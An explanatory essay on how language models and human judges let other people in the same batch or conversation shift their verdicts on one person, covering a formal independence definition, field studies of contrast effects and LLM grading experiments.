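# Keeping judgments about one person independent of other people in the same context

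## What it means to judge several people independently

Recruiters now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whom to interview. Teachers ask them to mark answers, and moderators ask them whose comments to take down. One request often contains many people. Judging them independently means basing each verdict only on that person's file and the standard, so that it would be the same whoever else was in the request. Human judges find this hard, and language models can fail at it too, partly because of the way they produce text.

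### Ten applications in one prompt

Suppose a hospital has one nursing post to fill, and ten people, A to J, apply. The requirements resemble those in the University of Nottingham's *Person specification* for a staff nurse in Band 5, the pay band where newly qualified nurses start in Britain's National Health Service. They include current registration with the Nursing and Midwifery Council and the ability to explain complex and sensitive matters to patients. The ward manager pastes the requirements and all ten applications into a single prompt, and asks the model to score each applicant out of 20 and shortlist anyone who reaches the decision threshold of 14.

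A human panel would normally assess each applicant separately. Under the scoring guide from NHS Jobs (2024), the health service's recruitment site, for example, panel members open applications one at a time and score each against essential and desirable criteria.

The model has everything in front of it at once. Its context window is the text it can read when it produces the next word, including what it has already written. It writes from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) after another, and every token can depend on the whole window. When it reaches G, the seventh applicant, the window holds the requirements, all ten applications and the six verdicts it has just written. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, a study of social-media comments, student answers and reviews, write this as a product with one factor per verdict. For the nursing post, G's factor is

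p(y_7 | x_1, …, x_10, y_1, …, y_6)

where the x's are the applications and the y's are the verdicts. So there are two channels through which the other applicants can reach G: their texts, and the verdicts on those who came before her. H, I and J count as well, since the model has read their applications even though it has not scored them yet. Nothing in the formula forces the model to use the other nine files, and a model could in principle learn to ignore them. Nothing in it keeps them out, either.

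### How people end up in the same context

Batching means putting several items in one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. When the items are people, the others in the prompt are a person's neighbours. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) proposed batching as a way to cut N model calls to N/b, where b is the number of items per prompt. It saves tokens mostly because the user sends the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. If the nursing requirements and scoring rules run to 2,000 tokens and each application to 1,500, ten separate prompts use 35,000 input tokens and one shared prompt uses 17,000.

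The saving is larger with short items, such as the tweets used in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026). Labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one variable. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by over 80%. Anthropic's *Content moderation* guide recommends batching when moderation need not happen in real time, but warns that larger batches might slightly lower quality.

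Recruiters also work under pressure. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters, who said that employers demanded they use AI and that they received so many applications they could hardly read them unaided. One asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and the job description. Another moves applicants on to interview "almost blindly" once an AI agent has approved them. In a workflow like that, people are unlikely to notice if one applicant's file has shifted the verdict on another.

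"Batch" can also mean a set of separate requests submitted together, which doesn't compromise independence. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once, at half price, and handles each one independently. If ten applicants are submitted as ten requests, each has its own context window, so the model judges each applicant without seeing the others.

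Applications can also end up in the same context when nobody decided to batch them. If the manager pastes them one after another into the same chat, the seventh reply can depend on the six earlier applications and replies, though not on the three applications still to come. Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training page on screening résumés with Copilot in Word, has an odder case. Copilot accepts three files per prompt, so the trainee first attaches the job description and two résumés and gets a report ranking the two applicants. The trainee then attaches that report with the remaining two résumés, leaving out the job description. The exercise asks for a ranking, so some comparison is intended, but the last two applicants are judged against the written assessments of the first two instead of the job description.

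When the model is an agent, meaning it carries out a task over many steps, its context can also include memory from earlier work. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes agents that keep a memory file across sessions and receive it as part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) tests hiring assistants that draw on what recruiters and candidates did in earlier projects. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), an agent working on new tasks retrieves another agent's past attempts, along with the scores an evaluator gave them. If a system like this judged applicants, last month's verdicts may be in the context window when the model scores G.

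### The definition

Xie and Alanwar call the property separability. They describe the context c of an item i by three things. Its slot is its place in the batch, the order is the sequence in which its neighbours appear, and the membership is which neighbours it has. Let Y_i(c) be the verdict on i in context c. The grader is independent if, for every item i and any two contexts c and c′,

Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′).

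The manager can change G's slot by moving her application from seventh place to first and leaving the other nine in sequence, so that the model writes her verdict first. The manager can change the order by keeping G seventh and swapping B with the outstanding J, so that the model scores J before it reaches G. The membership changes if D withdraws and a late applicant, K, takes the vacant slot. G's application is the same in every case, and an independent grader gives her the same score each time.

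The condition is demanding because it covers so many cases. The same ten files can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If thirty people had applied and the manager had read their files in groups of ten, G could have been grouped with any of 10,015,005 sets of nine other applicants. Nobody can check them all, so in practice testers sample a few.

The definition can apply to scores or to decisions. The version for decisions is weaker, because it still holds if a new neighbour lowers G's score from 17 to 16 but she keeps her place on the shortlist. Xie and Alanwar compare batches of one size. A grader could give G a 13 in every possible batch of ten but a 15 in single-item grading, where her application has a prompt to itself. Anyone who wants to use batched verdicts in place of single ones therefore has to count "no neighbours" as one of the contexts.

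One answer from their data shows a failure to judge independently. Asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, a student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grader marked this correct, as did Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when given the answer alone. The same model marked it partially correct in two random batches of 25 and correct in a third, despite an instruction in the prompt to judge each answer on its own.

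The probability of such a disagreement depends on p, the share of contexts in which G gets a yes. For two contexts drawn independently at random, the first gives a yes and the second a no with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the two decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If G makes the shortlist in 80% of contexts, two managers who use the same model but happen to put the batch together differently would disagree about her with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This probability is highest, at one half, when p is 0.5, and is zero only when p is 0 or 1.

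The average of this chance over everybody is the expected flip rate, the share of people whose decision differs between two random contexts. If seven of the ten applicants get the same decision in every context and the other three have p = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, those three have flip chances of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.18. These add up to 1, so on average one decision in ten would change. Real rates have to be measured, and Xie and Alanwar found that the rates on ambiguous items were well above the noise level.

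The quantity p is different from the model's confidence within one prompt, which is a poor guide to what the model would answer in another prompt. Qwen3-4B gave "correct" a probability of 0.97 when it graded the student's answer alone, but it gave "partially correct" a probability of 1.00 when it graded the same answer in the first batch.

### Noise, order, group bias and accuracy

A model can return different verdicts on the same prompt, most obviously when the software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a model grade each short student answer ten times and kept a grade only if enough of the runs agreed. Other students' answers had no influence on the grades, but the runs still disagreed on some answers. The strictest setting required 95% agreement, which with ten runs means all ten. At that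 setting, 85.6% of answers kept a grade on a correct/incorrect scale and only 54% on a five-way scale.

Noise of this kind could alone produce G's 0.32, if the model said yes to her in 80% of runs regardless of who else was in the context. For a noisy grader, the definition therefore has to require that each verdict be equally likely in c and c′. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tests something close to this on models that answer batches of questions about a single text, such as whether a customer is asking for a refund. It counts two answers as the same if their probabilities differ by no more than 0.05 on every outcome, and reports that 19 of 21 models answer each question independently of the rest of the batch. Those models return probabilities over fixed options, and many are built very differently from a chatbot that writes ten verdicts in a row.

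Some noise remains even without random sampling. Xie and Alanwar always had the model choose the most probable token, yet 0.5–2.1% of decisions on comments and student answers changed when they ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel on the graphics card. A flip rate means little unless it is compared with a measurement of this baseline noise.

Order invariance is a weaker property than independence. A grader is order-invariant if shuffling a batch doesn't change any verdict. Suppose a model calculates the average quality of the ten applications and shortlists those above it. Shuffling can't affect G's verdict, but replacing a weak D with a brilliant K raises the average and may drop G from the list. Taking a majority vote over several shuffles doesn't guarantee independence either. Xie and Alanwar prove that it averages away the effects of slot and order but leaves the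 main effect of batch membership in place.

Fairness audits also measure something other than independence. Surati and colleagues cite several that measured racial and gender discrimination in hiring models. A model that took two points off every applicant with a foreign-sounding name, regardless of who else was in the context, should fail such an audit even though its judgments would be perfectly independent. A model could also pass the audit while its scores changed with the other applicants in the context, as long as they changed as much for one group as for another.

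Independent judgments can also be inaccurate. A grader that gives everyone 10 out of 20 judges each person independently, but its grades are useless because they don't reflect the quality of the work. In a similar case from Feng, a dummy model that ignores the text and spreads its probability evenly over the options scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than any of the 21 real models, while answering no better than chance.

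Decisions can also change while accuracy stays the same, and this case is more likely to mislead people. Suppose two differently arranged batches of the same ten nursing applications each produce two wrong decisions, so both are 80% accurate. If the mistakes fall on different people, four applicants get a different decision in the second batch. In general, if the error rates are e_A and e_B, and e_AB is the share of people whom both batches get wrong, the flip rate for yes/no decisions is e_A + e_B − 2e_AB. Here, that is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.4. Pipal and colleagues found that six of eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets. That is good news for a researcher who wants totals, but an applicant cares about their own decision, and the result doesn't show whether each tweet kept its label.

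### Three hard cases

In the nursing example, the other nine files contained nothing about G, so any influence they had on the judgment of her was suspect. In other cases, one person's file may contain information about another.

If two students hand in word-for-word identical essays, an independent grader must give them the same mark. Suppose a teacher removes the names and puts the essays in slots 3 and 8 of one batch. Swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so the marks in those slots also stay the same. But the first student's essay has moved from slot 3 to slot 8, and under independence moving an essay cannot change its mark, so the two marks must be equal.

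A teacher who sees both essays still learns that somebody may have copied, which neither essay shows alone. This is evidence about whose work the essay is, not how good its argument is, so the teacher can mark each essay by itself and check for copying across the class separately. Matching short answers are only weak evidence of copying, since many students will write the same correct sentence. Xie and Alanwar removed 338 duplicate texts from their student answers before sampling, so their results do not cover duplicate answers.

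The reference letter is a harder case. B's referee writes that she supervised both B and G, and that G was better at calming distressed relatives. The sentence is in B's file, but it describes G's ability in a skill the post requires. If a model raises G's score because of it, G does better in batches that contain B, which violates the definition. Few people would object to this the way they would if G did better because B's application was badly written. The problem is that the sentence is only in B's file. Once the manager copies it into G's file, the model can use it to raise G's score equally in every context, which satisfies the definition.

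We can distinguish these two kinds of influence by copying everything the neighbour's file contains about a person into that person's own file, then removing the neighbour. If the verdict stays the same, the neighbour was supplying evidence, but if it changes, the neighbour was shifting the standard for how good an application must look to earn a 14. Let e_i(c) be everything in context c that bears on person i. The amended condition is that Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′) whenever e_i(c) = e_i(c′). For people whose files have nothing to do with each other, this reduces to the original definition.

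Deciding what "bears on" a person still takes judgment. The letter also ranks B below G, and how much that should hurt B depends on how good G is, which only G's file can show. A shifted standard is also not always worse. Pipal and colleagues found that several of the models they tested labelled the topic of tweets more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets helped show where one category ends and the next begins. Whether people should have to accept that kind of help from strangers' files is a question about norms.

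In the last case, one person's file can affect both the evidence about another person and the standard used to judge them. Two nurses, L and M, were on shift when a patient received the wrong dose, and each has a disciplinary file containing only their own account. L writes that M drew up the syringe, and M writes that L did. A model that sees only L's file may well blame M, and a model that sees only M's file may blame L, so strict isolation can produce two findings that cannot both be true. It makes more sense to establish what happened once, using both files, enter the same findings in each, and then judge the nurses separately. Separate judgment still matters because the nurses may have done different things wrong. Suppose the findings show that M drew up the dose and falsified the chart afterwards, while L failed to check a label. M's falsification is not evidence about whether L checked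 the label, but it can make L's failure seem minor. If L receives only a mild warning for that reason, L has been judged by comparison with M.

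## Contrast and assimilation in human judges

Psychologists studying people first described the two main ways in which neighbours change a judgment. In a contrast effect, the judgment moves away from the neighbours, so G looks weaker after the outstanding J. In assimilation, it moves towards them, so G looks stronger after J. Language models show both effects too. Some of the research on people covers real decisions about jobs, grants and asylum claims, and much of it is about why a judgment moves one way and not the other.

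### Interviews, essays and résumés

In an early laboratory experiment, Wexley and colleagues (1972) showed people videotaped job interviews. Applicants of average suitability got higher ratings after weak applicants than after strong ones. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) likewise reported that readers rated an average essay lower if they had just read good ones. Experiments like these can't show how much the effect matters when trained people make decisions with real consequences.

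Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied two selection processes with real consequences. The first awards a prestigious German study grant. The data cover 29,466 interviews at 312 weekend workshops, where each evaluator interviews twelve candidates and rates them from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a vote to admit. The second is hiring at a large consulting company, with data from 8,423 interviews, where an interviewer typically sees three applicants in a day.

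In both processes, the organisers assign candidates to evaluators and time slots almost at random, so whether a candidate follows a strong or a weak one is mostly luck. Radbruch and Schiprowski measured the previous candidate's quality by averaging the ratings from two evaluators other than the one under study. Those two had met different candidates beforehand, so their errors should be unrelated.

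Candidates got lower ratings when the others in the sequence were better, and the previous candidate had about three times the effect of the average other candidate. After voting to admit someone, a grant evaluator was 5.7 percentage points less likely to vote for the next candidate, a relative drop of about 15% from the average of 37%. At the consulting company, the drop was 13 points from an average of 31%, or about 40% in relative terms. The abstract highlights this 40% figure, which comes from the smaller dataset and is not a correlation of −0.4. Sequence length seems to explain the gap between the two processes, since the drop in the grant interviews was about 10 points in the second and third slots but about 3 points in the last three.

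Later candidates also mattered, because grant evaluators finalise their ratings after meeting everyone. A strong candidate in slot 9 tended to lower the rating of the one in slot 4. In the nursing example, H, I and J could affect G's score in the same way.

Every candidate received three independent assessments, which dilutes one evaluator's error but doesn't remove it. Two of the three could follow another candidate's interview. For each of those two preceding candidates who got a yes, the candidate's chance of a grant fell by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25%. The chance of a job offer also fell by about a fifth. The effect on votes roughly halved when an hour or more separated two interviews, and it nearly vanished after an overnight break. Experience from earlier workshops and interviewer training made no difference. In early 2023 the grant programme began to warn evaluators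 about contrast effects in its briefing, but the effect did not shrink significantly, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out that the warning halved it.

To explain why the previous candidate stands out, Radbruch and Schiprowski use a model of associative recall, the idea that a situation brings similar past situations to mind. The evaluator's valuation V of a candidate of perceived quality q is

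V = q + σ(q − n)

where n is a norm made up of remembered candidates, and σ is the salience of the difference, which grows as the difference gets larger. The norm is a weighted average of the earlier candidates' qualities. Each one's weight is its similarity to the current interview divided by the sum of all the similarities, and similarity covers time as well as traits such as gender and field of study.

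Suppose a candidate of quality 8 follows two others, one of quality 10 and one of quality 6, and the more recent interview is three times as similar to hers as the earlier one. If the candidate of quality 10 came just before her, the norm is (3 × 10 + 1 × 6)/4 = 9. If the candidate of quality 6 did, it is (3 × 6 + 1 × 10)/4 = 7. Holding σ at 0.5 for simplicity, her valuation is 7.5 in the first order and 8.5 in the second. A yes requires 8, so she gets one only in the second order.

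Because the weights are shares of a total, giving more weight to one memory leaves less for the others. The grant data fit this well. A yes vote for the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chance by about 8 points when the previous candidate was more similar to the current one than the candidate before that was, and by about 2 points when the previous candidate was less similar. The effect of recency was also relative. An interview that ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier had more influence if it was the last one than if another had taken place in between.

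In these interviews, the neighbouring candidate's quality skewed the judgments. *Lowering the Playing Field* (Kessler, Low and Shan, 2022) reports an effect of the neighbour's identity. Seventy-two employers each rated 40 invented résumés with randomly drawn names, grades and work experience. The employers had a reason to answer honestly, since the researchers used the ratings to match them with real students. A résumé was rated 0.19 points lower on a ten-point scale, or 4%, when it came directly after a white man's than when it came after a woman's or minority candidate's. A grade average 0.1 points lower would reduce a candidate's rating by about the same amount.

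Kessler and colleagues call this a contrast effect, but an ordinary contrast effect would lower ratings most after the candidates employers like best. Here, the quality of the previous résumé made no difference by itself. Among strong résumés, employers rated white men about 0.4 points higher than women and minority candidates, and they didn't mark down the résumé that followed a white man's. Among weak résumés, white men got no such bonus, yet employers rated the next résumé 0.37 points lower. The explanation Kessler and colleagues favour is that employers who can't justify a high rating for a weak white man mark down the next person instead, which makes him look better by comparison. That fits the pattern, but they inferred it afterwards from the ratings, and the main estimate is only a little over two standard errors from zero, so the finding needs replication.

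### Asylum cases and loan applications

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied 150,357 decisions by 357 US asylum judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges generally hear them in the order they were filed. Over the whole sample, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Some judges grant or refuse nearly every claim from certain countries, so the previous case has little chance to affect their decisions on those claims. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded those judges and looked at consecutive cases on the same day in which both applicants had come forward themselves or both had applied after the authorities caught them. The gap in that group was 3.3 points, and it was about three times as large when the two applicants had the same nationality as when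 they didn't.

Unlike those asylum decisions, loan decisions can be checked against a known outcome. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Indian loan officers screened real past applications, six per session, in random order. Officers who earned a flat sum for every approval were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 percentage points. The effect persisted when the analysis controlled for whether the loan had performed, so the officers were making mistakes. When officers were paid for correct decisions, the effect in the full sample was indistinguishable from zero.

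More experienced loan officers and asylum judges also showed less of the effect, but experience made no difference to Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviewers. Perhaps experience helps only where it teaches people to get more information from each file. Chen and colleagues also studied baseball umpires, who have to call a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone. The effect of the previous call was ten to fifteen times larger on pitches near the edge of that zone than on obvious ones. If the same is true of applicants, those near the decision threshold are affected most.

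Chen and colleagues calculate the share of decisions that the previous decision reverses as −2βa(1 − a), where a is the overall share of yes decisions and β is the change in the chance of a yes after a yes. The share is 9% for the moderate loan officers on flat pay and 1.6% for the asylum cases with the 3.3-point gap. Applied to Radbruch and Schiprowski's figures, the same formula gives 2.7% of the grant votes (2 × 0.057 × 0.37 × 0.63) and 5.6% of the hiring votes. Ratings change more often than votes. In an earlier version of their paper, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021) estimated that about 15% of grant candidates would get a different rating if evaluators compared everyone with an objective norm instead of the people they happened to remember.

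### When judgments move towards the neighbours

Judges sometimes show assimilation rather than contrast, moving a score towards the previous one instead of away from it. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) found this in gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics, where a gymnast tended to score higher after a high-scoring one. Teams don't send out their gymnasts in random order, so real differences in ability might account for part of this. The researchers avoided that problem in an experiment where experienced judges scored a routine after seeing a better or a worse one. The judges' scores moved towards the first performance if they believed both gymnasts came from the same country, and away from it if they believed the gymnasts came from different countries.

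In the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's explanation, a judge comparing two people first forms a quick impression of whether they are alike, then searches for evidence that fits. In similarity testing, a manager who starts from the idea that G is like J notices the strengths they share and scores G higher. In difference testing, the manager starts from the idea that they are unlike, notices what G lacks, and scores her lower.

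Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless explain the switch between assimilation and contrast differently. In their inclusion/exclusion model, people judge something by comparing their mental picture of it with a standard. Another person in the same context produces assimilation if included in that picture, but can become the standard if excluded, which produces contrast. In their best-known example, people who had just thought about a politician caught up in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, because they now included him in their picture of the group. But they trusted other individual politicians more, because the others looked honest compared with him. Similarly, J might improve the ward manager's opinion of this year's applicants while worsening the manager's opinion of G.

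Both theories are weak in that they can explain either result afterwards, unless researchers settle in advance whether a judge will treat two people as alike. The field data don't obviously agree with Mussweiler. Belonging to the same national team produced assimilation among gymnasts, but sharing a nationality strengthened the negative effect among asylum applicants, and sharing a gender or field of study strengthened it among grant candidates. Surface similarity may determine whom the judge remembers, while the direction of the effect depends on how the judge then uses the memory, which would reconcile these findings. An interviewer whose job is to tell candidates apart will probably look for differences. Radbruch and Schiprowski make a similar argument for leaving assimilation out of their main model.

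### Parducci's range-frequency model

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a theory in the 1960s that gives numbers instead of only a direction. It describes how people rate things such as weights or exam results when they see a whole set of them. According to Parducci, people compromise between two habits. They spread the rating scale evenly over the range from the lowest item to the highest, and they also try to use each part of the scale about equally often. The judgment J of an item, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

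J = wR + (1 − w)F

The range value R is the item's distance above the lowest item, divided by the distance between the lowest and the highest. The frequency value F is (rank − 1)/(N − 1), where rank is counted from the bottom of the N items. The weight w sets how much the range matters compared with rank.

Suppose a candidate's application is worth 70 on some fixed measure. In the pool {40, 50, 60, 70, 80}, R is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75. She ranks fourth from the bottom out of five, so F is 3/4 = 0.75, and J is 0.75 whatever the weight. In the pool {60, 70, 85, 90, 95}, R is (70 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 0.29. She ranks second from the bottom, so F is 1/4 = 0.25, and with equal weights J is about 0.27. On the nursing scale of 0 to 20, the same application would get about 15 in the first pool and 5 in the second, so it would meet the threshold of 14 only in the first.

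Her rating can fall even when the pools have the same range. The pool {40, 70, 75, 78, 80} has the same lowest and highest scores as the weaker pool, so R is still 0.75, but she now ranks second from the bottom, so F falls to 0.25. With equal weights, J is 0.5, which is a rating of 10.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, tested this with marks. They asked 160 undergraduates to rate invented students, most of them on the basis of two exam scores, on a nine-point scale from very, very bad to very, very good. Forty of the students appeared in two different classes. The other 120 members of the class mostly had low totals in one version and high totals in the other, over the same range. The 40 shared students got higher ratings in the weaker class, as the model predicts. (Mellers and Birnbaum define F slightly differently, as the share of the pool below the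 item. That would make the candidate's F values 0.6 and 0.2 in the first two pools, without changing the direction.)

Mellers and Birnbaum also asked whether a weak class changes how good each exam score seems or only the rating that people attach to an overall impression. The data suggested that only the rating changes, because the values people placed on each score, inferred from their ratings, were almost identical in the two classes. So a judge can mark somebody down without seeing them as any worse. This does no harm if the judge only has to rank one class, but with a fixed pass mark it can cause a student to fail who would have passed in a weaker class.

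The formula is too simple to describe a real panel. It always gives the worst person in the pool a 0 and the best a 1, even if all of them are excellent, whereas interviewers bring some outside standard. It also ignores order, so it can't explain why the previous candidate matters more than the others. And it can only produce contrast, since a better neighbour never raises R or F.

### Contrast, streaks or quotas

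In the interview, asylum and loan data, a person is less likely to get a yes if the previous person got one. Contrast would produce this pattern, because the interviewer would compare G with J and find her weaker. The pattern could also come from the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that random streaks are rarer than they are. The interviewer would then expect G to be weak before meeting her, because two outstanding applicants in a row seem unlikely. A quota would also produce the pattern, because the interviewer may think G is as good as J but have already given out all the yeses allowed.

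Chen and colleagues model the gambler's fallacy by assuming that the judge treats cases like balls drawn from a small urn without replacement. If the judge imagines ten cases, three of which deserve a yes, the first has a 3/10 chance of deserving one. For the next case, the judge puts the chance at 2/9 (22%) after a yes and 3/9 (33%) after a no, although the true chance stays at 30%. The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence in the file, so the fallacy should distort decisions most when the evidence is unclear.

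The explanations predict different results in several tests:

| Comparison | Contrast | Gambler's fallacy | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| No then yes, against yes then no | Fewer yeses after "no then yes" | Fewer yeses after "no then yes" | No difference |
| A better predecessor, with the same verdict | Fewer yeses | No difference in the simplest version | No difference |
| Two yeses in a row, against one | Depends on whether both people stay in mind | Fewer yeses | Fewer yeses |
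| The judge's forecast before seeing the next case | No change | Lower after a yes | No change |

Asylum judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a refusal followed by a grant than after two refusals. Their grant rate after a grant followed by a refusal was not significantly different from their rate after two refusals. This counts against quotas as the explanation, because a grant uses up the same amount of a quota whenever it came. The umpires showed a similar pattern but the loan officers didn't, possibly because their sessions were so short. The judges, umpires, loan officers, grant evaluators and consultants had no official quotas.

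People can set themselves a quota, though. Simonsohn and Gino (2013) found in about 9,000 MBA admission interviews that applicants got lower scores when the interviewer had already given high scores that day. They suggested that interviewers were aiming for a certain number of positive decisions per day. Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that a private target might explain why the average quality of the whole sequence matters in their data. Learning might also explain it if evaluators are unsure what the standard is and infer it from the people they meet. Neither would easily explain why the previous candidate carries extra weight, since somebody keeping count or learning should treat all earlier candidates alike.

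Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are harder to separate, and two groups of researchers reached different conclusions. Chen and colleagues found that, after accounting for the previous verdict, the quality of the previous case had no reliable effect on the next asylum or loan decision. That favours the simple gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski ran the same kind of test and found that the previous candidate's quality did still matter. They also found no sign that two yeses in a row hurt the next candidate more than the effect of a single yes would predict. In the hiring data, strong mathematical and analytical skills in one applicant lowered the next applicant's score for those skills more than their score for leadership and teamwork. A general belief that good applicants don't come in pairs would not easily explain that difference.

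The evidence for contrast therefore looks stronger in the interviews than in the courts, but neither result is decisive. In the courts, Chen and colleagues may have measured the quality of the previous case badly, which would hide a contrast effect. In the interviews, the gambler's fallacy could also explain why the previous candidate's quality matters, if an exceptional candidate makes the interviewer expect a weak one more strongly. That expectation might also change how the judge perceives the next person, in which case the fallacy would cause the contrast.

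Decision records can't settle this, because they don't show what the judge expected before opening the next file. An experiment could measure that expectation. One group of interviewers would watch J's interview, forecast how good the next applicant will be, and then rate G. A second group would watch J and rate G without making a forecast, in case forecasting itself changes the rating. Two more groups would do the same after watching a weak applicant instead of J. Lower forecasts after J than after the weak applicant would be evidence of the gambler's fallacy. If the forecasts are the same but G's rating is still lower after J, contrast is the better explanation. To rule out a quota as well, the interviewers could watch J without giving a verdict, so that they haven't already used one of their acceptances when they rate G.

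## Contrast and assimilation in language models

Testing a model for contrast or assimilation requires putting the same item after strong neighbours in one prompt and weak neighbours in another, then comparing its scores. Few experiments do this, and most of those use search passages, computer code, comments or refund requests instead of people's files. Their results are mixed, and much seems to depend on whether the model responds to the neighbours' content or to the verdicts on them.

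### Passages after strong and weak neighbours

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment, reported in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*. They used search queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", and passages already graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the exact answer). They ran 20 trials for each of ten queries. In each trial, they put a few grade-2 passages after grade-3 passages in one batch and after grade-0 passages in another, then had a model score the passages in each batch together. The grade-2 passages were the same in both batches, so any difference in their scores came from the passages before them.

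In batches of four earlier and four later passages, all four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta) gave the later passages lower scores when the earlier ones were excellent than when they were irrelevant. This contrast was statistically significant for nine of the ten queries in GPT-4 and for eight in each of the other models. In longer batches, it persisted in every model except the larger, 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. In that model, it disappeared with four earlier and eight later passages and reversed with eight of each.

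The abstract's claim that contrast appears for every model and batch length is therefore too strong. But the reversal is weak evidence of assimilation. It occurred in one of twelve combinations of model and batch length, with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The experiment also didn't include scores for the grade-2 passages alone, so we can't tell whether the excellent passages lowered the grade-2 scores or the irrelevant passages raised them.

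In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to shrink the effect by telling the model to imitate a personality. They tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries, using ten personalities, each high or low on one of the "Big Five" traits, such as openness or neuroticism. They compared each personality with the ordinary prompt in eight combinations of batch length and passage grade. Low neuroticism reduced the effect in six of the eight combinations for every model. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5, so a prompt that reduces the effect in one model may leave it unchanged or increase it in another.

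The follow-up measured only the size of the gap, so a change from contrast to assimilation wouldn't show up in the results. It also didn't measure accuracy. A personality that led the model to give every passage a 2 would eliminate the gap but make the scores worthless.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, did include items judged alone, though these were sums of money. They asked models how winning or losing each sum would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each prompt contained only one sum, even small amounts often got ratings near the extremes. When the prompt contained all the sums, the ratings were almost proportional to the amounts, and when it contained only the model's own earlier trials and ratings, the results fell in between. The models seem to have spread their ratings over the scale based on the other sums, as people do in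 Parducci's theory. So the rating of a small win can change a lot when the model also sees larger ones.

### Verdicts that build up in a conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier items and verdicts in the same chat affect yes/no judgments of code, forum comments and meals. The models judged each item in a fresh conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% no, 90% yes or evenly split. The experiment covered 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used 84,088 calls.

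Temkit reports a shift of about five percentage points and describes it as a pull towards the history, and towards "no" in particular. The paper's own formula gives a different picture. The score is

BS = P(r\* | history) − P(r\* | no history)

where r\* is "no" after a mostly-no or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly-yes history. A positive score means that the model moved towards the history's main answer and a negative score that it moved away. The score after mostly-no histories was negative, so by the formula the models said no less often than in a fresh conversation. The table converts the three published averages into changes in the share of yes answers.

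| Earlier answers | Published score | Answer the score tracks | Change in yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | No | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | No | +10.1 points |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | Yes | +5.3 points |

The headline five-point figure is the simple average of the three scores (−0.054). It combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes", so it doesn't measure a shift towards either answer.

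Other results in the paper support its formula over its text. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, called five borderline comments inappropriate in all ten runs without a history. After ten mostly-no turns, it called the same comments appropriate in all ten runs, and Temkit scores each comment as −1. In a separate test on code, the model's probability of starting its answer with "Yes" was 0.13 in a fresh conversation and rose after both kinds of history. For Llama 3.2 3B, this probability started at 0.14 and also rose after both.

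If the formula is right, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and mostly-no histories had the largest effect. The share of yes answers was about 6 percentage points higher after mostly-no histories than after mostly-yes ones, which is a contrast effect. However, that difference comes from subtracting published averages, and Temkit didn't test it.

Temkit also separates items that match the history, such as bad code after a run of "no" answers, from items that oppose it, such as good code after the same run. The score, which measures movement from the answer given in a fresh conversation, averaged +0.055 for matching items and −0.116 for opposing ones. Temkit takes this to mean that models follow the history when the item agrees with it and otherwise stick to the item's own evidence. But a model that stuck to the evidence would score about zero on opposing items.

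The split is poor evidence of assimilation, because a general drift towards yes could produce all of it. In each subject, 14 of the 21 test items, including the ambiguous ones, count as deserving a yes. If a model becomes more lenient about those items, the change counts as following a mostly-yes history but as moving away from a mostly-no one. Judgments of the clearly bad items hardly changed.

Several findings do not depend on how the signs are interpreted. The model's most common answer with a history differed from its most common answer without one in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The average score was −0.135 for items on which the model was most uncertain without a history and −0.041 for items on which it always gave the same answer, so judgments of borderline people would probably be affected most. Fifty earlier turns had no more effect than five. In two small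 models judging code, five mostly-no turns had the same effect whether they came before 45 balanced turns, after them or spread among them. Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviewers, by contrast, were most affected by the candidate they had just seen.

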